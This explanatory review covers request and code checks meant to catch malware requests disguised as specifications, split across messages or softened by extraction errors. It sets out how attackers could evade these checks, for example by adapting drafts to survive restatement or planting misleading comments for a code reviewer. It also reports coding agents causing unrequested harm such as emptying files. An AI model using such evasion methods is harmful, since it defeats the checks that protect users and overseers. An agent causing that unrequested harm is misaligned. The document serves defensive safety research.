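SpecReveal first uses an auxiliary model to restate the request as a plain description of what the finished system would do. A detector, also a language model, then scores the risk of the original request and the restatement separately. SpecReveal keeps the higher score. It rejects the request if that score reaches a high threshold, sends it for review if the score falls between a medium threshold and the high one, and otherwise passes it to the coding model.

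Because only the higher score counts, a low score on the restatement can't offset a high score on the original. But a false alarm on either text is enough to block a legitimate request.

Each request needs one restatement and two judgements. SpecReveal works without retraining the coding model or accessing its internal states, so a company could put it in front of a hosted model. No request in the tests fell in the review band, so they don't show how useful that category would be.

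### What the restatement adds

Chen and colleagues sampled 100 of the 160 attack prompts that SpecCloak had produced for OpenAI's o4-mini. The sample covered all eight malware categories and included both failed and successful prompts. They paired these with 100 harmless programming requests from the same categories and used o4-mini as the detector.

| Rule for flagging a request | Attacks caught (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 100) |
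|---|---|---|
| Original looks harmful | 90 | 12 |
| Restatement looks harmful | 88 | 18 |
| Either looks harmful (SpecReveal's default) | 98 | 21 |
| Both look harmful | 80 | 9 |

Checking the restatement as well as the original request caught eight of the ten attacks that checking the original alone had missed, but it also flagged nine of the 88 harmless requests that had passed. The restatement therefore helps distinguish attacks from harmless requests, because it flagged a much larger share of the missed attacks. In ordinary use, however, attacks are much rarer than harmless requests, so the extra false positives would far outnumber the extra catches.

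Most of the protection came from using o4-mini as a detector. It flagged 90 of the 100 sampled prompts without any restatement, but refused only 46 of the 160 prompts when it had to write the code. Chen and colleagues designed SpecReveal to restore warning signs that the specification format suppresses, but o4-mini could evidently detect most of those signs when that was its only task.

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 96.88%, not 98%. That is 155 out of 160, so it probably comes from a run on the full set of generated prompts, which the paper describes but doesn't report on separately. The two figures can both be right, because if SpecReveal caught 98 of the 100 sampled prompts and 57 of the other 60, the total would be 155.

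An automatic judge had marked 69 of the 100 sampled attacks as successful against o4-mini. SpecReveal caught 67 of these and all 31 of the others.

### Do the two checks miss the same attacks?

A second check adds little if it fails on the same requests as the first. The original check missed 10% of attacks and the restatement check missed 12%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.2 attacks in 100. Both checks missed the same two attacks. Independent checks with these error rates would share at least two misses about a third of the time, so the result is consistent with independence.

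Chen and colleagues accurately describe the two sets of failures as "nearly disjoint", but any two checks that each miss about a tenth of attacks will rarely miss the same one unless their errors are correlated. The figures therefore don't show that either check is especially good at catching attacks the other misses.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake:

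shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. For SpecReveal, ρ is about 0.08 for missed attacks and about 0.55 for false positives. If the checks had been independent, both would have wrongly flagged the same harmless request about 2 times in 100, but they did so 9 times in 100.

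That overlap lowers SpecReveal's false-positive rate. As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out, a system that raises an alarm when any of its detectors does must have a false-positive rate between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. For SpecReveal, that range is 18% to 30%. The rate would be about 28% if the detectors' errors were independent, but it is actually 21%, probably because some harmless programs look risky however they are described.

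SpecReveal uses the same detector for both texts. An alternative is to use models from two different developers, but Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from this when models judged whether claims were true. In one set of tests, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

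A system could also reject requests that both checks flag and send those that only one flags to a human reviewer, which would give the review category a purpose. Both checks flagged 80 attacks and nine harmless requests, while exactly one flagged another 18 attacks and 12 harmless requests. Chen and colleagues didn't test this approach. As a more cautious option, they suggest rejecting only requests that both checks flag, but that misses twice as many attacks as checking the original alone and wrongly rejects only three fewer harmless requests.

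### Comparison with other request checks

Chen and colleagues ran three existing defences on the same 200 requests. The closest competitor was Spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. It marks untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from the instructions it should follow. In the adapted version, o4-mini was told to treat the marked request as data and then judged it.

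This caught 94 attacks and flagged 14 harmless requests. SpecReveal's lead of four attacks is too small to rule out chance, and it came with seven more false positives. Spotlighting also needs no restatement. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but report no results. The combination seems worth testing. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns which delimiters a system uses could insert their own. They recommend marking the text throughout or encoding it instead.

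Erase-and-Check deletes parts of a request and flags it if the original or any shortened version looks harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed it for attacks that add a meaningless string to a harmful request. If the deletions remove the whole string, the check runs on the plain request. This gives a mathematical guarantee for strings up to a chosen length, but not for requests reworded as specifications, because deleting words doesn't recover the original wording.

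Erase-and-Check caught 90 attacks and flagged 12 harmless requests, the same totals as o4-mini's check of the original request. Chen and colleagues had first reported a much worse result, then found that they had programmed the decision rule backwards. The ten attacks that Erase-and-Check missed were all among the 69 that had apparently worked. This fits Karne's finding that safety monitors tend to miss the requests that models answer.

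The matching totals may not show that deleting words adds nothing, because the two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the instructions to the judge. With two weaker judges, Erase-and-Check caught fewer attacks than the check on the original request. That should be impossible if both tests used the same judgement of the full request, since Erase-and-Check can only add alarms.

WildGuard, a safety classifier trained on about 87,000 examples covering 13 general categories of risk, did far worse. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), adding the classifier to a chat system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. On the coding requests, it flagged 27 attacks and 25 harmless requests, so it could barely tell them apart. Chen and colleagues didn't report WildGuard's results on the restatements, which would show whether a plain description can make an existing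 general-purpose classifier useful for code.

### The choice of judge

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with three smaller models as judges. Each cell shows how many of 100 attacks were caught, then how many of 100 harmless requests were flagged.

| Check | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 15 / 0 | 46 / 13 | 97 / 37 | 90 / 12 |
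| Restatement only | 35 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 93 / 49 | 88 / 18 |
| Either | 40 / 0 | 71 / 13 | 100 / 49 | 98 / 21 |
| Spotlighting | 8 / 13 | 64 / 37 | 99 / 37 | 94 / 14 |
| Erase-and-Check | 4 / 0 | 33 / 13 | 100 / 87 | 90 / 12 |

The same rule catches between 40 and 100 attacks, depending on which model is the judge. Qwen caught every attack, but this has little practical value because it also flagged nearly half of the harmless requests.

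Llama and Mistral performed better when they judged only the restatement than when they judged only the original. Llama caught more than twice as many attacks, still with no false positives. Mistral caught 17 more attacks, and the number of harmless requests it flagged fell from 13 to zero. These results are the best evidence that judges can detect harm in a plain description that they miss in a specification. The two judges that already flagged most of the original attacks caught slightly fewer when they saw only the restatement, and they raised more false alarms.

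The checks also failed together more often with a weaker judge. Mistral missed 54 attacks in their original form, 37 when restated, and 29 in both forms. If the errors had been independent, it would have missed about 20 in both. So the near-independence seen with o4-mini doesn't hold for every detector. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the same model wrote the restatements in every test, so some of the differences between columns may come from the restatements rather than the judging.

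The same model can also be lenient in one setup and strict in another. Llama 3 8B flagged no harmless requests as SpecReveal's judge, but it flagged 13 as Spotlighting's. It was much stricter still when Wang and colleagues used it as the only scorer in SRD-GUARD, their defence that scores several direct rewrites of a request. The defended models then refused 37% and 50% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The two studies used different types of request, scoring instructions and thresholds.

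*ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between language models that judged the same responses to jailbreaks. Anyone planning to use SpecReveal would need to test it again with their own detector.

### Which harmless requests it flags

In the main test, every attack was a specification and every harmless request was in ordinary English. A detector could have scored well just by flagging specifications, which would make it useless to engineers who write them for honest reasons. To test for this, Chen and colleagues ran the checks on 104 harmless requests in ordinary English and 104 harmless specifications. The table shows the percentage each check flagged, with o4-mini as the judge.

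| Check | Ordinary English | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Restatement only | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Either | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Both | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Spotlighting | 17.3 | 10.6 |
| Erase-and-Check | 32.7 | 33.7 |

With o4-mini, SpecReveal flagged specifications no more often than ordinary requests, so it wasn't just reacting to the format. But Qwen, judging only the original text, flagged 83.7% of the harmless specifications and only 37% of the ordinary English requests in the main test. It may therefore have caught many of the attacks because of their format.

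The restatement again added about nine false positives per hundred requests in both formats, which more than doubled the rate for specifications. Chen and colleagues wrote the harmless specifications for their experiments, so real engineering documents, which may be longer and less orderly, could give different results.

Erase-and-Check flagged about a third of the requests in each format, compared with only 12% of similar English requests in the main test. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the suspicious fragments that deletion leaves behind, but that doesn't explain why the rate was so much lower in the main test.

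SpecReveal's false positives in the main test were concentrated in two categories. It flagged 8 of the 13 harmless requests paired with trojans and 11 of the 12 in a mixed category called "others", but only 2 of the remaining 75. Many of the requests in the two affected categories were dual-use, such as tools for administering networks or programs that run in the background and restart with the computer. A team building websites could therefore see a false positive rate far below the overall 21%, while a team managing servers could see one far above it.

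A different threshold is unlikely to solve this, because the legitimate tool and the malicious one can have the same plain description, as in the folder-upload example. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found language models less reliable as judges when the type of harm was nuanced, so a different detector may only flag a different set of dual-use requests.

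Two other defences suggest that a second view of a request need not cause so many refusals of harmless requests. In SRD-GUARD, the rewrites greatly improved protection and slightly reduced refusals of harmless questions, which were 8.5% and 16.5% for the two protected models without the rewrites. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also blocks a request if either of two checks flags it, and it caused refusals of only about 2% of harmless prompts. But both studies used general prompts, which probably included few requests for programs that closely resemble malware.

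### Attackers who know about the restatement

The attacks weren't optimised against SpecReveal. SpecCloak had already screened each draft for apparent harm during its rounds of criticism, much as SpecReveal checks the original request. But SpecCloak never checked a restatement of the draft, so the test may overstate how robust SpecReveal's restatement check is.

An attacker who knew about the defence could add a restatement step to those rounds and keep only the drafts that passed. Chen and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. They tested SpecReveal only on SpecCloak's specifications, not on requests hidden in commit messages, verse or other formats.

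For ransomware, this attacker would have to make the auxiliary model leave out the encryption or the demand for payment, since an accurate description would reveal the harm. The attacker wouldn't need to do this for the stolen-folder program, because even an accurate restatement of it looks harmless.

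## What gets lost in extraction, and can the loss be detected?

Extraction can drop the one detail that makes a request harmful, and a check that receives only the extracted text can't recover it. A system that also keeps the original request can sometimes detect the loss by comparing the two texts. In tests, such a comparison stopped nearly all harmful questions hidden in code but hardly any fluent jailbreak texts, probably because extraction leaves the content of those jailbreaks almost unchanged.

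### Five kinds of extraction error

Suppose a user asks for a script that sends every new file on a colleague's laptop to a server without the colleague's knowledge. The table shows five ways an extractor could misstate this request.

| Error | What the extractor returns | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Watches a folder for new files" | Hides harm, but can also cause false alarms |
| Softening | "Syncs a folder with a server" | Hides harm |
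| Overgeneralisation | "Automates file management" | Hides harm |
| Invention | "Uploads new files with the owner's consent" | Either |
| Reading too little of the conversation | "Starts a script when the computer starts" | Hides harm, but can also cause false alarms |

Overgeneralisation replaces the action with a category so broad that it also covers harmless programs, whereas softening keeps the action. In the last row, the extractor has read only the user's latest message, which asks for the script to run when the computer starts. The user described the script itself in earlier messages.

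The same errors can make an honest request look suspicious. Suppose a user asks for a script that backs up their own files and requests confirmation before each upload. If the extractor omits that the files belong to the user and that the script requests confirmation, the result describes a program that copies files to a remote server unprompted. An extractor biased towards treating uploads as malicious might add the word "secretly". Softening and overgeneralisation rarely cause false alarms because they make a request sound more ordinary.

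Few studies count these errors separately. The ratings of the Verilog extractor, for example, put lost details and leftover text in the same grade.

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives a fuller account of errors in a related task. AssumptionMiner is a tool that lists the decisions a coding model made without being asked, such as how to store passwords. Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks with a reference list of 676 such decisions. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the extractor, the tool missed 167 decisions and added 130 that weren't on the list. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, it missed 181 and added 113. A decision placed in the wrong category counts as both a miss and an addition.

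These counts are generous because an extracted item counted as correct if it belonged to the right category, even if it described a different decision. Under a stricter rule that also compared the descriptions, Qwen's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.65, which works out to about 430 correct items instead of 509. An extraction can therefore look complete when someone checks only that it covers the right topics.

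One of the missed decisions was to keep a program's data only in memory, which no name in the code indicated. One of the invented decisions was that login tokens expire after an hour. The code had no expiry rule, so this invention would make the program look safer than it is. Wu attributes such inventions to a tendency of language models to over-specify security when asked to audit code.

The study provides limited evidence about safety checks. GPT-4o produced the reference list, and people verified only the part covering 30 tasks. Only five of the 676 decisions concerned security. The extractor also worked on ordinary code. An attacker can choose wording that makes omission or softening more likely, so error rates could be higher on disguised requests.

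### Harm spread over several messages

An attacker can make an extractor miss the intent behind a harmful task by splitting the task across several messages. One message might ask for a script that lists new files, and a later one for a way to upload a file. In *MOCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,601 conversations that build towards a malicious program in up to five messages. The model also labelled each message as benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious, taking the earlier messages into account.

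In the paper's sample conversation, the labels go from benign to malicious, and the last message asks the model to combine the earlier pieces. An extractor would find almost nothing to report if it read only that message, but could find the harm before the end if it read the whole conversation.

All 19 models tested refused the split requests less often than single-message ones. The refusal rate fell by 45.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Splitting may not explain the whole drop, because the conversations also used jailbreak techniques in the individual steps. Wahed and colleagues didn't run the generated code, so the results don't show how much of it was working malware. They also wrote the conversations in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt each message to the model's last reply. The models all date from early 2025 or before.

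Training can make models better at following such conversations. After training on MOCHA's single-message and split requests, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B refused 79.8% of the test prompts, up from 49.0%. Refusals of requests for logic bombs, a type of malware that Wahed and colleagues had left out of the training data, rose from 38.0% to 71.0%. The model's scores on ordinary programming tasks barely changed, but those tasks don't include long, harmless conversations about topics like firewalls or remote access, where false alarms are more likely.

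A model can read the whole conversation and still extract the wrong intent, even when the user is honest. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who added details, corrected themselves or moved on to a related task. After each message, GPT-5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted. In conversations about school mathematics problems, it was right 98% of the time when the user had added details twice, but only 82% when the user had changed task twice.

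Even when the extraction is perfect, earlier messages can affect the model if they remain in the conversation. Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct restatement of the full request with every message. When users changed task while asking for database queries, this raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in one message. Adding an extraction to a long conversation may therefore help less than replacing the old messages with it, although removing them makes any extraction error more serious.

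### Why a check can't recover a lost detail

Yin and colleagues describe a basic limit on extraction in their paper on DoubtProbe. They state that if two requests differ in a detail relevant to harm but an extractor returns the same result for both, no method working only from that result can be guaranteed to restore the detail correctly for both requests.

The proof is that the method receives the same input for both requests, so it gives the same output, which can't match two different versions of the detail. Choosing the output at random doesn't help, because each output has the same probability for both requests, so the chances of getting the first request right and getting the second right can't add up to more than 100%.

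The argument also applies to safety checks. Suppose one user has the owner's permission to copy the files in a folder, and another admits that the owner doesn't know. If both requests become "a program that uploads each new file in a folder to a remote server", a check that receives only this sentence can't tell the requests apart. Even a more capable judge would have to either block both and inconvenience the honest user, or pass both and help the thief.

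A longer extraction makes such collisions less likely, but it leaves more room for the framing and style cues that the defence is meant to remove. Keeping the original request for a separate check, as SpecReveal does, avoids this trade-off. But the proof also applies to the original request, so no check on the text can distinguish between two users who type the same words for different purposes.

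### Using the loss as a warning

DoubtProbe uses lost details as a sign of an attack. Yin and colleagues reason that a jailbreak often scatters or encodes its harmful content, so extraction should lose more of that content than it would lose from an honest request.

A language model first turns the request into a structured record. The record contains the type of task, the stated goal and a short preview of each block of code, text, data or constraints. It also notes any encoding or multi-step assembly. The model is instructed not to guess at hidden motives or judge safety. The system then reconstructs the request from the record alone, so this step can't restore anything the record lacks.

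A comparator compares the original request with the record and the reconstruction to find important details that have disappeared or become weaker. Only a separate audit assesses whether the request is dangerous. The system blocks the request if either the comparator or the audit finds a problem. The extractor therefore doesn't need to recognise a disguised request, provided that the comparator detects what is missing.

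Yin and colleagues tested the system with Qwen2.5-72B, and also ran the comparison and the audit separately. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for three of the attacks. DAN ("do anything now") prompts tell the model to play a character with no rules. The reworded requests come from the attack in which a second model repeatedly revises a request.

| Version | Harmful questions in code | DAN prompts | Reworded requests |
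|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.2 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Comparison only | 0.4 | 42.3 | 34.2 |
| Audit only | 8.7 | 32.6 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 24.9 | 4.9 |

The comparison was very effective against questions hidden in code but had almost no effect on DAN prompts. A DAN prompt can be long and manipulative without encoding anything, so a faithful reconstruction contains the same story and question. The audit worked much better on the reworded requests, perhaps because their harmful aim was still readable.

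The 15.2% success rate for undefended code prompts is probably too low, because the prompts fall into five groups of equal size whose reported rates average about 24%. Most of that average comes from one group with a success rate of 96.9%. DoubtProbe cut that group's rate to 0.2%, so the 15.2% figure probably makes the defence look less effective than it was.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, made these code prompts by disguising 520 general harmful requests as code-completion tasks. Wahed and colleagues count only 36 coding prompts in the collection the requests come from. The result shows that DoubtProbe can detect a harmful question hidden inside code, but it does not test requests for malware. When the user wants malware, the code is the harmful product, and extraction may lose nothing from a plain request for it.

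The specifications in the SpecCloak study could be especially hard for the comparator to flag, because they set out a program's functions in an orderly list that should be easy to convert into a structured record and back. The audit would then have to detect the harm without help from the comparison. Yin and colleagues didn't test such requests.

### Softening as a signal

In the DAN results, the comparison alone reduced the attack success rate by 0.5 percentage points, and the audit alone by 10.2. If each had made the same decisions in the full system, together they could have reduced it by at most 10.7 points, leaving a rate of at least 32.1%. The reported rate is 24.9%, and the separate results don't explain the difference.

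One possible explanation is that the audit works differently in the full system. According to the main text, the audit reads only the original request, but under the published instructions it also receives the reconstruction and must block the request if the reconstruction has softened a harmful aim. The audit may therefore have recognised some DAN prompts from what the extractor had made milder. Random variation between runs could also have contributed. A direct test would be to run the full system with and without giving the audit the reconstruction.

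If this explanation is right, softening is a useful warning when a judge can read both versions and checks for it. A judge given only "syncs a folder with a server" has no reason to flag the request, but if it also reads "without the colleague's knowledge" in the original, it can recognise both the harm and that the extractor left it out.

Using one judge for both jobs worked less well. When the comparator checked for danger as well as lost details, with no separate audit, DAN prompts succeeded 32.1% of the time.

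### False alarms and adaptive attacks

With DoubtProbe, the system refused 2.2% of 805 ordinary instructions and 1.6% of 775 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama 3.1 70B, these refusal rates rose to 6.8% and 2.3%. Attacks using the code prompts still succeeded only 0.4% of the time, down from 64.6% without a defence.

Neither collection of harmless requests is specific to programming, which matters because the comparator could block harmless requests that contain code. In one case that Yin and colleagues describe, it blocked a harmful request because the reconstruction summarised three blocks of code in general terms, a reason unrelated to harm. An honest programmer who pastes three functions and asks the model to finish them could be blocked for the same reason, since a record with short previews can't reproduce long code in full.

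A fair test would include harmless questions in the same code format as the attacks, and ordinary requests containing long pieces of code. If the comparator blocked these too, much of its success would come from rejecting the format. Chen and colleagues ran a similar control for SpecReveal by writing harmless specifications.

The case is also weaker evidence for the comparison than it appears, because a summary table shows that the audit alone let the request through, while the detailed record shows that the audit blocked it. The results across all the prompts better show what each part contributes.

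Yin and colleagues also describe two requests that passed both checks, although their benchmark labels them harmful. One asked how to reach undecided voters with AI-written political messages, and mentioned no deception. Many people wouldn't consider it harmful, so the DAN success rate may include some acceptable answers. The other asked for a detailed account of an illegal act as part of a thriller. The reconstruction preserved the fiction and the illegal act, so the comparator detected no loss, and the audit accepted the request as fiction.

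Attacks that could keep trying new prompts succeeded more often than prompts prepared in advance. Yin and colleagues ran three automated attacks against the full system, each with 100 harmful goals. A search that mutates prompts succeeded 4% of the time, one that evolves a population of prompts 22%, and repeated rewording 10%, about twice the rate for requests reworded in advance.

None of these attacks was designed to survive reconstruction. An attacker who knew how the comparator worked could avoid encodings and unusual structures and write a short request that is easy to reproduce. That would leave the audit as the only real obstacle, and the audit alone let through about a third of the DAN prompts.

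### Testing an extraction directly

A system can also test an extraction's accuracy without treating errors as evidence of an attack. Tack and colleagues needed such tests because they built each simulated conversation around a request extracted from an existing problem. If the extractor omitted a condition, the conversation would lead to a different problem.

Their coverage test gives a language model the original problem and the extraction, and rejects the extraction if any information needed for the solution is missing. This should catch the omitted upload in the folder example. Its instructions are less suited to catching invented details, because an extraction can contain everything necessary and still include something false.

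They also test for answer equivalence. A model solves both the original problem and a plain-language version of the extraction, and the extraction passes if its answer matches either the original's answer or the known correct one. This can expose an extraction that looks complete but has changed the task. A live coding request has no known answer, so a defence would have to rely on comparing the two results.

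For code, the equivalent would be to write a program from each version and run the same tests on both. If one program uploads files and the other only watches a folder, a test that checks the server would reveal the difference. But programs written from "syncs a folder with a server" and "sends files without the owner's knowledge" might pass the same tests. The method also requires the system to generate code from a request that it hasn't yet judged safe.

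A simpler test checks whether the rewrite preserves exact details. When Tack and colleagues had a model rewrite users' messages in a more natural style, they checked that it kept numbers, names, quoted text and other fixed values. If any were missing, the model tried again with a list of them, and if that failed, the system kept the original wording. A rewriting defence could use this check to preserve file types and server addresses. It would need a different fallback, though, because sending the original wording to the coding model would let an attacker bypass the defence by making the request hard to rewrite.

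To guard against invented details, Wu suggests requiring evidence in the text before the extractor reports a security decision. For requests, the extractor would have to quote the words that support each part of its extraction. An extraction that added "with the owner's consent" would then fail unless the user had written something to that effect. The claim could still be false, since an attacker can write that the owner agreed.

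Using more than one extractor can reduce omissions. In Wu's tests, Qwen and DeepSeek together found 82.3% of the reference decisions, compared with 75.3% and 73.2% separately, and the share of false additions stayed at about a fifth. The remaining misses show that two extractors can overlook the same decision.

AssumptionMiner also shows its list to the developer, who can correct it before the system changes the code. An honest programmer has good reason to correct an extraction that has lost a file type or invented a requirement. But a malicious user would approve a harmless-sounding extraction such as "syncs a folder with a server", so a safety check can't treat the user's approval as proof that the extraction is accurate.

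## How do extraction errors weaken safety checks on the generated code?

An extraction error can make the request check and the code check miss the same harmful request, so the two checks together may protect much less than you would expect from their separate miss rates. Nobody appears to have measured this effect directly, but related experiments show that a false, reassuring description of a program can lead language models to overlook problems in its code. A system should therefore have at least one code check that doesn't use the extraction.

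Suppose again that an extractor softens a request for a script that secretly copies a colleague's files to "syncs a folder with a server", and the request check passes it. If the coding model then writes the secret version from the user's own words, the extractor's mistake can affect the code check in three ways:

- The code check receives the extraction as an account of what the program is for, and interprets the code accordingly.
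- The code check tests only whether the program does what the extraction describes.
- The system uses a weaker code check because the request seemed harmless.

### How shared errors add up

In an example with invented rates, the extractor softens 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and describes the other 900 accurately. Both checks do much worse on the softened requests, and the coding model writes a program for every request that passes the request check.

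| | Accurate extraction | Softened extraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Request check misses | 45 (5%) | 80 (80%) | 125 |
| Code check then misses | 4.5 (10%) | 48 (60%) | 52.5 |

About 52 harmful programs get through. The softened requests are a tenth of the total, but they account for about nine-tenths of these programs.

This problem would not show in the checks' overall miss rates. The request check misses 12.5% of requests, and the code check would miss 15% if it examined all 1,000 programs. Multiplying these rates, as if the checks failed independently, gives an estimate of only 19 programs that both checks miss. Under Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors, the true figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, so even a modest correlation can nearly triple the number of failures.

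Halving the request check's miss rate on accurately described requests would stop only about two more programs. A code check that did not use the extraction would miss only 10% of the softened requests as well, and so would stop 40 more.

Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, tested a two-layer defence against text that an attacker plants in comments or documentation so that a coding model writes vulnerable code. One layer looks for suspicious wording in the prompt, and the other examines the generated code with scanners and other automated tests. On the same 560 test cases, the prompt layer had a detection rate of 73.3%, the code layer 67.8%, and the two together 89.1%.

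If the layers had failed independently, the combined rate would have been about 91.4%, which is within the study's margin of error. Their errors probably overlapped so little because the code layer doesn't rely on the prompt layer's interpretation of the request. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when an extraction links the two checks. The study also covers vulnerabilities rather than requests for malware, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The code layer reuses some of the tools that had labelled the code as vulnerable, which may make it look more accurate than it is.

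Researchers could test this directly by giving the code check a fixed set of malicious programs, each with an accurate, softened or incomplete extraction. The change in the check's miss rate would show how much each kind of error weakens it. They would also need to report how often both checks missed the same request, which can't be calculated from separate miss rates. No published study appears to have run such a test for malware requests.

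### When the code check trusts the description

The closest evidence comes from experiments that give a model false information about code and ask it to find vulnerabilities. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one patched. An analysis program wrote notes on the safeguards in each function, such as a check that an input isn't too long. In some trials, Liu and Gao replaced the true notes with a false assurance that a missing safeguard was present, or with a false alarm that an existing one was missing.

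Across eleven model configurations, false assurances that a safeguard was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about missing safeguards never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Models tend to look for a safeguard described as missing and find it, but often don't check for one described as present.

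A softened extraction resembles a false assurance, so this asymmetry weakens the code check. Errors that make a program sound harmless may go unexamined, while those that make it sound dangerous get a second look. Purpose may be even harder to check than the notes were. A model can look for a missing length test in the code, but if an extractor invents the words "with the owner's consent", the code may contain nothing to disprove them.

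General assurances can have much larger effects. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of them. When the prompt firmly stated that the code didn't have that type of vulnerability, GPT-4o-mini flagged 3.6%. The same statement lowered detection by 16 to 60 percentage points for four other models, but by only 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

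A milder suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than two points for four of the six models, but by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An extraction such as "syncs a folder with a server" is probably closer to the milder suggestion, because it contains no explicit claim that the code is secure. It may therefore lower detection slightly with some reviewing models and severely with others.

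The fall for GPT-4o-mini is also weak evidence about its skill at finding vulnerabilities. With the neutral prompt, it flagged 96.8% of the patched files too, so it went from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eight models. Changing the context made the models more or less likely to flag code, but hardly improved their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

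One of their experiments is especially relevant to systems that pass the request check's verdict on to the code check. They told models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a piece of code as either safe or vulnerable. Six of the eight models detected more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the earlier verdict was "vulnerable", by as much as 41 points, but GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 detected about 9 points fewer. So a developer can't assume that a wrong verdict will affect every model in the same direction.

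Comments and variable names in a program can also affect how a model judges it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs correctly solved programming problems. Adding a comment that declared the code correct reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%. Replacing variable names with random letters reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect C++ programs from 79.3% to 66.7%. The models remained biased even when they wrote test cases before judging.

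If the coding model copies a cover story from the request into its comments, a code check could receive the same false account from both the extractor and the program, and treat the agreement as confirmation.

Most of this research concerns accidental flaws, but Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) studied malicious code. The company had found scripts containing hidden text meant to mislead its detection systems. Mitchell's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that Cloudflare then tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts with added comments. Blunt manipulation affected the results less than the ratio of deceptive comments to code.

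However, Liu and Gao cite a 100-sample benchmark in which misleading comments did not significantly affect the most advanced models. Whether an extraction error affects the review probably depends on both the reviewing model and the form of the description.

### When the code check only looks for a match

Some code checks compare the program with the extraction. They can confirm that the program does what the extraction describes, but they may not detect what else it does. The script that secretly copies a colleague's files would pass because it does sync a folder with a server, as the extraction says. The sabotaged circuits in the experiments by Yang and colleagues passed their tests in the same way.

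*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such tests can miss even when the user is honest. Each of its 150 tasks has one test for whether a coding agent did the job and another for a particular harmful side effect. In one task, the agent has to write a script that merges two files without adding the same content again if it runs twice. One solution does this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked for.

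On average, the most advanced agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but they also caused the harm in 58.2% of all tasks and completed only 37.0% without causing it. The researchers had selected tasks that led weaker agents to cause harm, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. They do show that a program can pass a test of the requested function while destroying data.

A stricter comparison could also flag anything the program does that the extraction doesn't mention. In the colleague example, it might flag the code that hides the copying, so the extraction error would help expose the attack. But a one-sentence extraction omits many ordinary details, such as log files and repeated connection attempts, so this check could flag most legitimate programs.

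This check also works only if the coding model saw the original request. If a rewriter has already softened the request, as in the earlier keystroke example, the program will match the description exactly and still work as a spying tool.

An inaccurate description can also make a correct program look wrong. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. A safety check could therefore reject an honest user's working program because the extractor misunderstood the request.

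### When the verdict on the request determines the check

Running a program or having an expert review it takes time, so a system might save its most thorough code checks for requests that look risky. An extraction that makes a harmful request look safer than it is would then let the resulting program avoid those checks.

The coding assistant described in *AlquistCoder* has a related design weakness. Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2025) built it for a competition in which university teams attacked and defended such systems. A classifier first sorts each request as benign, sensitive or malicious. The coding model then answers benign requests in full, answers sensitive ones briefly and politely refuses malicious ones.

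A second classifier then checks any code in the answers to benign and sensitive requests for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Its training labels came from a tool that scans for such flaws. But malware doesn't need to contain any. A program for stealing files can handle its inputs safely, encrypt its connections and store its passwords properly.

If the first classifier wrongly labelled a request for such a program as benign, the second could therefore pass the code while doing its own task correctly. This is an inference from the design, since Kobza and colleagues didn't report such a case. The coding model might still refuse the request, because it was also trained to refuse malicious ones.

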